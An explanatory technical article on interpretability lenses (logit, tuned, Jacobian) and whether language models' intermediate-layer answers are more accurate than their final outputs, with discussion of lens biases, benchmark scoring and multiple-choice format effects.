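# Whether intermediate-layer readouts are more truthful than a language model's final output

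## What it means to read an answer before the last layer

A language model computes each piece of its answer in layers, and anyone with access to the model's internals can read off an answer before the last layer has run. Sometimes that early answer is right and the final one is wrong. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J prompts full of wrongly labelled examples, such as a favourable film review marked "Negative", followed by a new text to classify. Averaged over 14 datasets, the answer after layer 16 of 28 scored 47.7 percent, while the final answer scored 37.4 percent.

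An intermediate readout is an answer decoded from a layer before the last, and the final output is the full model's answer. We call one "more truthful" than the other only if it is correct more often. Comparing their accuracy does not show whether a model that gives a wrong answer intends to deceive.

### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split varies between models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state.

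Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the hidden states of the same token and earlier ones, never later ones. A small network called a multilayer perceptron then transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Both add to it, so that

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

where $h_l$ is the hidden state after $l$ layers and $F_l(h_l)$ is everything the next layer contributes. The running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to.

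After the last layer, $L$, the model normalizes the hidden state (LayerNorm, which brings the vector to a standard scale) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This matrix has one row per token in the vocabulary, some 50,000 for GPT-2 and over 250,000 for BLOOM, and the product is one score, or logit, per token. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

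The model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. For a longer answer, it appends that token to the text and runs again. An intermediate readout is therefore a prediction of one token at a time, and most experiments use questions with a one-word answer or a fixed list of candidate answers.

### The logit lens

Because every layer only adds to the sum, the final logits can be written in terms of the hidden state at any earlier layer:

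$$\text{logits} = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\Big)$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, obtain the logit lens from this by setting the remaining contributions to zero:

$$\text{logits}_l = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_l)$$

At any layer before the last, the lens gives the output the model would have produced if all the later layers had added nothing to the residual stream. At the last layer, there are no later layers to drop, so the lens returns the model's own output exactly.

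An invented example shows how a model's answer can change from one layer to the next. A model with four layers, two-dimensional hidden states and a three-token vocabulary is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" The unembedding rows are (1, 0) for Canberra, (0, 1) for Sydney and (0, 0.5) for Melbourne. The starting vector is zero, and the example leaves out normalization.

| After layer | Layer adds | Hidden state | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Top answer (probability) |
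|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 1.0) | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Sydney (45%) |
| 2 | (1.5, 0.5) | (2.0, 1.5) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | Canberra (53%) |
| 3 | (1.0, 0.0) | (3.0, 1.5) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | Canberra (75%) |
| 4 | (−0.5, 2.0) | (2.5, 3.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 | Sydney (65%) |

Canberra's margin over Sydney, the difference between their scores, is +1.5 after layer 3 and −1.0 after layer 4. The last layer flipped the answer mainly by adding two points to Sydney's score, while Canberra's fell by only half a point. The answer after the first layer was also wrong. Someone who didn't know the correct answer would see Sydney, Canberra, Canberra, Sydney and have no obvious reason to trust the middle two answers over the last.

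The architecture doesn't guarantee that the logit lens works. A model could compute exactly the same outputs while rotating its vectors into a new coordinate system at every layer and undoing the rotation only at the end. Its middle layers would hold the same information, but the logit lens would produce nonsense. Real models fall somewhere between this case and one where the lens works perfectly, so Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer.

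### Where the idea came from

Engineers first read out early answers to save computation. In 2015 Panda and colleagues attached simple classifiers to the layers of an image network and used their outputs to decide when to stop computing. In *BranchyNet*, Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017) trained such classifiers, as side exits, jointly with the main network. An image leaves at the first exit whose probabilities are concentrated enough (have low entropy). In their version of LeNet, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, 94 percent of images left at the first exit and the network ran 5.4 times as fast on an ordinary processor.

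Adding exits raised AlexNet's accuracy from 78.4 to 79.2 percent and lowered ResNet's from 80.7 to 79.2 percent. These differences do not isolate the effect of stopping early, because training the exits also changed the networks.

Early exit in language models works much the same way. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a confidence gate that accepts the early token if its probability exceeds a threshold and otherwise runs the remaining layers. The paper also checks whether the early token matches the one the full model would have chosen. This test is sensible for anyone who wants the same output with less computation, but it uses the final output as the standard, so "Canberra" after layer 3 would count as a mistake.

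How often a middle layer agrees with the final output depends heavily on the model. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states and logits at each layer with those at the end. In the older Llama2-7B, the similarity rises early and smoothly, while in Llama3-8B and the Qwen models it stays low for most layers and climbs steeply near the end. They then let each model stop as early as it could while losing about five points of accuracy, with the similarity to the final layer known in advance. On the MMLU question set, Llama2-7B could skip 4.7 percent of its layers and Llama3-8B only 0.2 percent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a newer model, is an exception at 7.3 percent. The middle layers of recent models can thus differ more from the final output, but similarity scores don't measure whether their answers are better.

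Early readouts had been used to save computation, but in 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist used them to study how a model reaches its answer. Belrose and colleagues credit nostalgebraist with this method, called the logit lens. The blog post applied GPT-2's own unembedding to its middle layers, with no extra training, and the decoded predictions converged fairly steadily on the final answer. Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to test whether the earlier answers were correct. They used the term "overthinking" for cases where an intermediate readout is right and the final output is wrong, as Kaya and colleagues had done for image networks in 2018.

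### A lens is not a probe

Another way to get an answer out of a hidden state is to train a classifier, called a probe, on hidden states from labelled examples of the task. The logit lens needs no task-specific training because it reuses the model's own output matrix.

For a question with two allowed answers, A and B, the relation between the two is easy to write down. The lens picks A whenever

$$(w_A - w_B) \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_l) > 0$$

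where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the unembedding rows of the two answers. This is already a linear classifier, only with weights that the model supplies. A linear probe on the same normalized hidden state could adopt those weights and do as well, so high lens accuracy implies that a probe could also succeed. The reverse does not hold. Suppose the hidden states in the Canberra example had a third coordinate that was positive for one answer and negative for the other, and every row of the unembedding had a zero in that place. A probe could read the answer from that coordinate perfectly. The lens would never register it.

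Halawi and colleagues conclude that lens accuracy is more meaningful than probe accuracy, because it shows that the correct answer lies along a direction the model later decodes from. They add, correctly, that high probe accuracy is often easy to achieve, because the task is easy and the vectors have thousands of coordinates. But Barez and colleagues point out that the lens is also correlational. It shows that information can be recovered from a hidden state, but not whether the later layers use it.

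The logit lens's top token can differ from the information that later layers use, as an example from Lincroft and colleagues shows. Their tool combines the lens with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and records how the output changes. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the lens at layer 20 ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the token "Tower". But when they copied that hidden state into a prompt asking for the city of the Colosseum, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

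### The question sets

Four benchmarks recur in this literature. Three of them, BoolQ, ARC and MMLU, mostly test whether a model can find or recall an answer, and their wrong options are not designed to exploit common misconceptions. BoolQ has yes/no questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. ARC has multiple-choice school science questions, divided into an easy set and a challenging set. MMLU has four-option questions from dozens of school, university and professional subjects.

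By contrast, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for falsehoods that are common in the training text, so learning that text well makes a model more likely to produce them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model predicted seven years of bad luck. The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories that some people answer wrongly because of superstition or misconception. Lin and colleagues tried candidate questions on that model, dropped those it consistently got right, and kept 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more, which they did not test. Two outside checkers disagreed with 6 to 7 percent of the reference answers, though the researchers suspect that some of this was the checkers' error.

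When models write free answers to these questions, "No comment" counts as truthful. A model that said nothing else would get a perfect score, so truthfulness in that sense is not correctness. The multiple-choice version avoids the problem by computing how probable the model finds each true and each false reference answer. Papers report three scores from it:

- MC1 is the share of questions on which the true answer gets the highest score. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes it as a choice among four or five options with one true answer.
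- MC2 is the share of probability that falls on the true answers, once the probabilities of all the reference answers add up to one.
- MC3 is the fraction of true answers that score above every false one, averaged over questions.

These definitions of MC2 and MC3 follow *CHAIR* (2025), but other papers define them differently. In *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025), MC2 is the share of questions where the true answers have more total probability than the false ones, and MC3 is the share where every true answer has a higher probability than every false one. Suppose a question has two true answers with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.10, and two false ones with 0.25 and 0.20. It scores 0.55 on MC2 and 0.5 on MC3 under the *CHAIR* definitions, but 1 and 0 under the others. MC2 gains reported in different papers may therefore not measure the same quantity.

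The probability version of MC2 also changes when all scores are multiplied by a constant, even if their order stays the same. *CHAIR* multiplies its scores by 300 for MC2, which doesn't affect MC1 or MC3. A layer with sharper probabilities can therefore get a different MC2 even if it ranks every answer the same way.

The old answer options are also flawed. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6 percent on the multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, acknowledged that the flaw could inflate scores and issued a new version. A layer's advantage on the old version might come from the wording of the options more than from facts.

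### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Intermediate layers are more truthful than the output" can mean any of the following:

1. On some questions, some layer is right and the final output is wrong.
2. One fixed layer is right more often, on average, than the final output.
3. That layer reveals what the model knows.

One question is enough to establish the existence claim, but the average claim requires counting losses as well as gains. If a layer corrects $r$ of the model's wrong answers and replaces $s$ of its right answers with wrong ones, out of $N$ questions, accuracy changes by $(r - s)/N$. A layer that corrects 10 answers out of 100 and makes 30 right answers wrong provides ten instances of the existence claim, but it is 20 points less accurate than the full model. The average claim also has to specify the kind of prompt. GPT-J's layer 16 was ten points more accurate than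 the full model when the examples in the prompt had wrong labels, but 1.5 points less accurate when the labels were right.

The claim about knowledge is the most interesting and the hardest to test. Halawi and colleagues started from the conjecture that a model given a harmful context knows the right answer but imitates the wrong one. Such a model would have latent knowledge, meaning information about the right answer that it could use but does not express. Two years earlier, Lin and colleagues had warned that interpretability research did not yet offer a systematic way to decide whether a model "knows" an answer.

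A middle layer may be more accurate than the final output only because it favours the answer the model leans towards before taking the prompt into account (a context-insensitive prior). Ignoring the context improves accuracy when the prompt is misleading. For example, if such a prompt leads the model to output "Sydney" as Australia's capital, a layer that yields "Canberra" for any question about the capital will be more accurate. But that layer would also yield "Canberra" for a question about where the Australian parliament sat in 1910, when the correct answer is Melbourne.

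## How reliable the lenses are

The model's own last step produces its final output, but an answer from a middle layer has to be read through a lens, which plays no part in how the model normally runs. Some of the difference between the two answers may therefore come from the lens. Researchers did the basic work on this with small models released between 2019 and 2023. Several papers from 2026 test lenses on newer models, and their results conflict on which lens is best.

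### Why the logit lens misreads a layer

The logit lens leaves out everything the later layers would have added. This omission would be fairly harmless if those contributions averaged zero over many texts, but they don't have to. If the last few layers add roughly the same vector to every hidden state, the unembedding adapts to that vector during training, and a hidden state without it will decode badly.

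A few very large coordinates also make the lenses less reliable. In Pythia 12B, the largest of a family of research models, Belrose and colleagues found two coordinates that vary enough to dominate the statistics of the hidden states. They first appear at layer 4. Normalization divides the whole vector by its spread, so these two coordinates shrink all the others. A token whose unembedding row has weight on either of the two can also get a very high or very low score regardless of the question.

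After removing these outliers, they still found that the way the coordinates vary together drifts from layer to layer, often changing sharply at the last one. The unembedding was trained only on last-layer vectors, and vectors from earlier layers are in a somewhat different format.

To measure how far this skews the readout, Belrose and colleagues took a large sample of text and averaged the probability that the final output gives to each token, $p(v)$. They did the same for the lens, $q(v)$. Errors that cancel out would leave the two averages equal. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

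$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. If tokens come up at the rates the model predicts, the lens typically gives them between a sixteenth and a thirty-second of the probability that the model does. By contrast, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, though one model is 75 times the size of the other. Unlike the logit lens, a weaker model still predicts each token about as often on average as a stronger one, even though it makes more mistakes.

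The lens failed more visibly on BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other models of that period. In more than half of the layers, its top token was often the input token. If a quiz prompt ends in "Answer:", that token would be the colon. A researcher who compares only the scores of the allowed answers might not notice, because one of them will always score highest, even if they all have very low probability.

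### Building the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues repaired the logit lens in two steps. First, they replaced the missing layers with a learned constant vector $b_l$ instead of zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l + b_l)$$

In the Canberra example, the last layer lowered Canberra's margin over Sydney by 2.5 points, from +1.5 to −1.0. Suppose the last layer lowers this margin by 0.8 points on average over ordinary text. If we include that average shift in the readout after layer 3, the readout is still Canberra, by 0.7 points. If the average shift were 2.5 points, the readout would be Sydney, matching the final output. The original disagreement would then have reflected only a correction that the last layer applies to text in general.

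The second step deals with the change of format. A matrix $A_l$ can undo a rotation like the one in the imaginary model of the previous section, and it can shrink coordinates that are too large. Together, the two steps give the tuned lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Each layer has its own matrix and vector. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only these, to minimize the average KL divergence between the final output and the readout:

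$$\min_{A_l,\, b_l} \; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_l(h_l))\big]$$

Belrose and colleagues trained their lenses for 250 steps on general text, about 65 million tokens in all. They could train a full set in under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, without using the correct answers. If the model outputs "Sydney" for the capital of Australia, training pushes the lens towards "Sydney" too. A probe trained on labelled answers could learn to work out the answer itself from information in the hidden state, but training doesn't reward a tuned lens for being right where the model is wrong. A lens with a full matrix still has a lot of freedom in how it transforms the hidden state, so *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses a version that can only rescale and shift each coordinate separately.

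The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better. *Darkness Visible* (2026) shows how much the choice of lens matters. It compares the two on about 205,000 tokens of text in a 12-layer model, counting how often the top token was the actual next token:

| Layer (0 to 11) | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
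| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

At layer 6, the tuned lens is nearly twice as accurate as the logit lens on the same hidden states, so an intermediate layer's measured accuracy depends on the lens as well as the layer. On this text, no layer is more accurate than the last one with either lens. However, the tuned lens ranked the right token first in at least one layer for 47 percent of tokens, while the final output was right for 39 percent. This means that about 8 percent of tokens had a correct intermediate readout and a wrong final output.

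Two equally good tuned lenses can give different readings. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained several variants for GPT-2 Small. One matched the final output about as closely as the standard tuned lens, with an average divergence of 0.539 against 0.543. Early layers were the hardest to match. Averaged over the layers, the two lenses had the same top token only 79 percent of the time. They would probably agree more often on a question with two allowed answers, but a gap of a few points in one layer could still depend on which lens someone trained.

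Most published lenses of this kind cover small models. Pettyjohn and colleagues report that earlier trained lenses covered models with up to about 20 billion parameters. They made training efficient enough to train 482 lenses for Llama-3.3-70B, covering the separate parts of each layer as well as the residual stream.

The fit also depends on the model's architecture. Some models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into scores. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compares Qwen3-4B, which does this, with Qwen3-8B, which doesn't, and finds that tuned lenses fit the early layers of Qwen3-4B much worse. In both models, the divergence from the final output rises again in the final layers, so a later reading isn't necessarily more faithful.

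### Does the model use what the lens reads?

A lens could predict the final output well from features that the model itself doesn't use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched the hidden states for the direction whose removal changed the tuned lens's output the most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed a direction by replacing a hidden state's value along it with the average value, so that it no longer distinguished one text from another.

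They then removed the same directions from the model's own hidden states, ran the remaining layers and measured how much the final output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. They found no direction that strongly affected the lens but had little effect on the model. Every direction they tested affected the model at least slightly, including some that barely affected the lens.

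Two outputs can be equally sensitive to a direction and still move in opposite ways, so Belrose and colleagues also compared how the outputs moved. In Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions, swapped in the values from an unrelated text, and checked whether the lens's prediction and the final output shifted towards the same tokens. They call the similarity between the two shifts stimulus-response alignment. Alignment was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. It was also higher in later layers than in earlier ones, so this test supports the earlier readouts less strongly.

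This is good evidence that the tuned lens isn't reading something irrelevant. But the models were tiny by current standards, and the texts were ordinary prose. The tests also compare whole distributions over the vocabulary, so a lens could do well on them and still get the margin between "yes" and "no" wrong.

### Lenses on newer models

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of their prompts required the model to identify Mars before it could give the answer, "red". The logit lens showed both words in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it produced only fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens had "red" as its top token from layer 38 onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks.

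Their explanation is that the tuned lens picks up early signals of what kind of token the answer will be, then gives the most likely token of that kind. For example, if the early hidden state only indicates that the answer is an Australian city, the lens may fill in whichever city usually follows in such contexts. That city could be correct even though the model has not yet computed the answer, so a correct early readout may not show that the model "knew" the answer at that layer.

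Gurnee and colleagues propose the Jacobian lens instead. For each layer, it measures how a small change to the hidden state would change the last layer's hidden states, at the same token and later ones, and averages this effect over a thousand prompts. The resulting matrix replaces $A_l$. On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, this lens found the step more often than the other two, and the tuned lens found it least often. On multi-step questions, removing the directions it identified changed the output about twice as much as removing those the other lenses identified.

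The Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the final output. Gurnee and colleagues see this as a strength, since they want to find the steps that lead to an answer. But it makes the lens harder to use for comparing answers, because one would expect it to disagree with the final output anyway. Its advantage also may not extend to every model. The forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* describes a test in which it scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that the lens averages many effects, and that this average need not resemble any one of them. The same doubt applies to the tuned lens, which also uses one fixed map per layer for every prompt.

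Another approach, introduced in *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026), runs a single hidden state through all the remaining layers while blocking attention to other tokens. On most of the 18 language models tested, which included Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b, it found the target concepts more often than the logit and Jacobian lenses did, and generally at earlier layers. So an answer that a logit lens fails to find at layer 10 may still be there. But this method also uses the later layers, so its readings don't strictly show what the model had computed before them. The tests also check whether a known concept is among the top tokens, not whether a quiz answer is right.

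### Frequent words as early guesses

The two standard lenses give almost opposite accounts of what a model is doing in its earliest layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, gave four models the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and used the tuned lens to track the top token at each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens in the language made up over 75 percent of the top tokens at the first layer, against 33 percent in the final output. About 80 percent of those early readouts changed by the final layer. They argue that the model starts with a statistical guess, such as "the", and refines it as it takes in more of the context.

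But when they applied the logit lens to the same layers, frequent tokens were a minority and rare ones dominated. They put this down to the logit lens's known trouble with early layers, which is reasonable. The harder question is whether the tuned lens itself adds the frequent tokens. Suppose an early hidden state contained no usable information about the next token. The best a tuned lens could then do is to output the same distribution every time, namely the final output's average over all text:

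$$q^*(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[p_{\text{final}}(v)\big]$$

Frequent tokens have the most probability in this average, so they would show up as early "guesses" even if the model hadn't made any.

In the first of two tests, Gupta and colleagues compared the average probability of each token under the tuned lens with its average probability in the final output, and the two matched. This shows that the lens doesn't exaggerate frequent tokens overall, but a lens that always gave the distribution above would also pass. They also argue that an artefact of training would appear at all layers, since the lens is trained with the same objective at each one. This isn't convincing, because a lens would fall back on token frequencies specifically where the hidden state contains little other useful information.

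In a stronger second test, they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B after reducing the weight of the token "the" in the training objective by a factor of 1,000. A lens that only reproduced average frequencies should then have almost stopped predicting "the", but "the" was still the second most common top token in the early layers. This suggests that the hidden states themselves favour it, though the test covers one token in one model. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a direction in the unembedding that tracks raw token frequency and whose weight varies with the input, which makes this explanation more plausible.

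Gurnee and colleagues found evidence for the other explanation in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect, and the tuned lens did better than the logit lens only because of the constant $b_l$. Since $b_l$ is the same for every prompt, the improvement in those layers doesn't come from anything the model has computed about the text. The question is still open, and the answer may differ between models.

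A correct early readout can be a coincidence. The word "the" makes up 4 to 5 percent of the tokens in Wikipedia, so a layer that always produces it will sometimes be right where the final output is wrong. Some of the 8 percent in the *Darkness Visible* comparison are probably coincidences of this kind.

### From general text to quiz questions

The tuned lens is trained to make each layer's readout agree with the final output, so it removes the differences that a fixed correction can explain. Any systematic disagreement that remains is therefore more informative than the same disagreement under the logit lens. When Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to repeat Halawi and colleagues' experiment with wrongly labelled examples, the middle layers were still more accurate than the final output.

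The lens may be less reliable on unusual prompts because it learned its corrections from general text, which rarely contains a series of wrongly labelled film reviews. It adds what the later layers usually do, and on such a prompt they may do something else. A disagreement between the lens and the final output would then show that the later layers are behaving unusually, but not that the model had computed one answer and then replaced it with another.

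One possible remedy is to train the lens on quiz prompts. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) did this with BoolQ questions and compared the trained lens with the logit lens on 100 other BoolQ questions. The choice of lens made little difference to the paper's measurements. But this was an exploratory check with a single training run, and it didn't include a tuned lens trained on general text, so it can't show how much the choice of training text matters.

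Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to four models answering quiz questions. According to the lens, the models first moved the allowed answers to the top of the ranking and only later chose between them. To check this without the lens, the researchers copied hidden states from a sentiment question into an MMLU question. When they copied at an early layer, the model still answered with A, B, C or D. From a certain layer on, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The lens predicted the layer of this switch well in three of the models. It failed in Llama3-8B, the newest, where "neutral" ranked near the top in the middle layers although it wasn't one of the options.

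Small changes to a prompt can also affect which layer does best. In *DecoderLens*, Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) studied Flan-T5, which has an encoder that processes the prompt and a decoder that generates the answer. They passed the outputs of the encoder's middle layers to the decoder and asked for the capital cities of 193 countries. With normal capitalization, some middle layers did better than the top encoder layer in all three sizes of the model. With lower-case prompts, the top layer always did best. They suspect this is because lower-case country names are more often split into several tokens, which the model has to combine first.

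### What a lens error can do to the comparison

Random errors usually make a middle layer look worse than it is. Suppose a question has two allowed answers, the layer favours the right one with probability $a$, and the lens flips the answer at random with probability $e$. The measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = a - e(2a - 1)$$

When $a$ is 70 percent and $e$ is 10 percent, the result is 66 percent. If a middle layer beats the final output despite such errors, the true gap is probably larger.

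The effect reverses when accuracy is below chance. With $a$ at 30 percent, the same lens gives 34 percent. Misleading prompts can push a model far below chance. In one test by Belrose and colleagues, an added instruction to print a wrong answer lowered Pythia 12B's accuracy on BoolQ from 67.1 percent to zero. A lens that produced only noise would have scored about 50 percent on those prompts and appeared far more truthful than the model. A middle layer's accuracy is therefore evidence that it is more truthful only if it beats both chance and the final output.

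A lens's bias towards particular answers can raise or lower its measured accuracy, even when that accuracy is above chance. Gupta and colleagues found some bias towards option A in the middle layers of Pythia-6.9B on MMLU, and on sentiment questions "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. For example, a full model that leans towards "negative" might classify 20 of 50 positive reviews and 48 of 50 negative ones correctly, for a total of 68. A lens that adds a fixed amount to the score of "positive" might correct 20 answers and spoil 8, for a total of 80. It would gain 12 points without being any better at telling positive reviews from negative ones. If the full model had leaned towards "positive" instead, the same lens would have lowered the total.

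## How scoring and answer format can create a gap

A lens scores every token in the vocabulary, and a researcher has to choose a rule for turning those scores into the layer's answer. The rule affects some layers more than others, so two layers with the same information about a question can differ widely in accuracy.

### All tokens or only the allowed answers

The strictest rule counts a layer as correct only if the right answer is its top token over the whole vocabulary. Candidate scoring compares only the scores of the allowed answers. Suppose the lens at layer 15 gives "the" a probability of 30 percent, "Positive" 2 percent and "Negative" 1 percent for a favourable film review. The layer is wrong under the strict rule but right under candidate scoring.

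By the last layer, a capable model usually ranks an allowed answer first, so the strict rule and candidate scoring mostly agree there. The strict rule therefore lowers the middle layers' scores most. Candidate scoring avoids this, but it also counts a layer as correct when its preference for the right answer is too weak to produce that answer. Halawi and colleagues compared only the labels in their main results, but they also tracked the labels' total probability. The accuracy gap between prompts with right and wrong examples appeared as that total rose, so it doesn't seem to come from layers that gave the labels almost no probability.

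Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, tracked the scores of answer letters across layers. In the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct, they copied hidden states between versions of a question that had the correct answer in different positions. Copying at layer 24 was enough to change the model's letter, but the letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29. They suggest that a choice needs a couple of layers of processing before it shows up in the token scores. A lens at layer 24 could therefore miss a choice the model has already made. But they studied only questions the model got right, so their results don't show how often a middle layer is right when the output is wrong.

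Unusual answer labels make the middle layers look worse. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, the middle layers of Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D, and the models switched to the letters in the prompt only in later layers. A middle layer that ranks "A" first could do badly under either scoring rule, even if the model has already picked the right option. The strict rule gives it no credit, and under candidate scoring its answer depends on small differences between the scores for Q, Z, R and X, which may all be low.

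The comparison is least fair when researchers score the layers by different rules. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave 1,200 yes/no questions to Qwen3-8B, and 113 of its written responses contained neither word. The model's accuracy was 84.8 percent when they graded the written responses and 94.3 percent when they compared only the scores of "YES" and "NO". If someone compared those two scores for a middle layer but graded written responses for the full model, the difference in scoring would give the middle layer an advantage of almost ten points.

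### Letters and positions

To answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, a model has to find the right answer and then match it to its letter. Researchers call this matching symbol binding. Wiegreffe and colleagues built a test that needs only the matching. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours. Every model could write "yellow", but some often chose the wrong letter. Similarly, a layer could favour the right answer when scored on the text of the options but not when scored on their letters.

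Many models are also biased toward certain answer letters regardless of the question. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) documents this in 20 models on three benchmarks. It concludes that the letters contribute more to the bias than the positions of the options do, because removing the letters and having the models choose between the option texts clearly reduced the bias, while shuffling the letters changed it little. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) disputes this conclusion because the effect of shuffling varied widely between models. Replacing A to D with rare symbols changed the bias unpredictably but didn't remove it.

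The preferred option also depends on the model. In *SCOPE* (2025), the ChatGPT and Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to favor the last. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoid option D. These are all older models, and current ones may have a larger or smaller bias.

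This bias could create a gap between layers if it enters at a particular depth. If it enters at layer 25, for example, a readout from layer 24 may be more accurate even though that layer contains no more information about the question. Some evidence suggests that the bias has specific sources inside the network. Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, reduced it by finding and removing such sources. Wiegreffe and colleagues also cite work in which changing a single vector in a multilayer perceptron substantially weakened GPT-2 models' preference for "A".

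Wiegreffe and colleagues put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn and averaged the results, so a layer that always picks the same letter scores exactly 25 percent. This prevents a biased layer from scoring higher just because the letter it picks most is correct more often than the others. It doesn't restore the accuracy a layer loses through bias, so a less biased layer can still look more truthful.

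### One token or the whole answer

Chat models normally answer in sentences, not in a single token. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first token's probabilities poorly predicted the answers that instruction-tuned models wrote. The probabilities also depended more on the prompt's format, and were more biased towards particular options, than the written answers. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the written answers generally scored better on MMLU. A middle layer that beats the final layer's first-token score may therefore not beat the answer a user would read.

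The gap can be very large if the model is allowed to reason in writing before it answers, a step that a single intermediate readout lacks. Villuri and colleagues' smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 50 percent when it had to answer immediately and 90.2 percent with up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning.

Choosing the right answer from a list is also easier than producing it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, give an example in which DeepSeek v3 picked the correct option but answered wrongly when it saw only the question. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics in both formats. Agreement between the multiple-choice scores and the correctness of the written answers was 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In most disagreements, the model picked the right option but wrote a wrong answer. A middle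 layer that ranks the true answer above three false ones may likewise be unable to produce it.

### Answer length

When the candidates are whole sentences, researchers usually add up the log probabilities of their tokens:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid \text{question}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Log probabilities are never positive, so each extra token tends to lower the total. Length normalization divides $S$ by the number of tokens, $n$.

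Suppose a true answer has ten tokens and a false one has six. At the last layer, the average log-probability per token is −0.8 for the true answer and −1.5 for the false one. The totals are −8 and −9, so the true answer scores higher. A middle layer's predictions are less certain, and every token scores one point lower. The totals are now −18 and −15, so the false answer scores higher. With length normalization, the true answer scores higher at both layers. If the false answer had been the longer one, the middle layer's uncertainty would have favoured the true answer.

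Both scoring rules are biased. Length normalization can favour long answers because the last few tokens of a long phrase are often easy to predict, which raises the phrase's average score per token.

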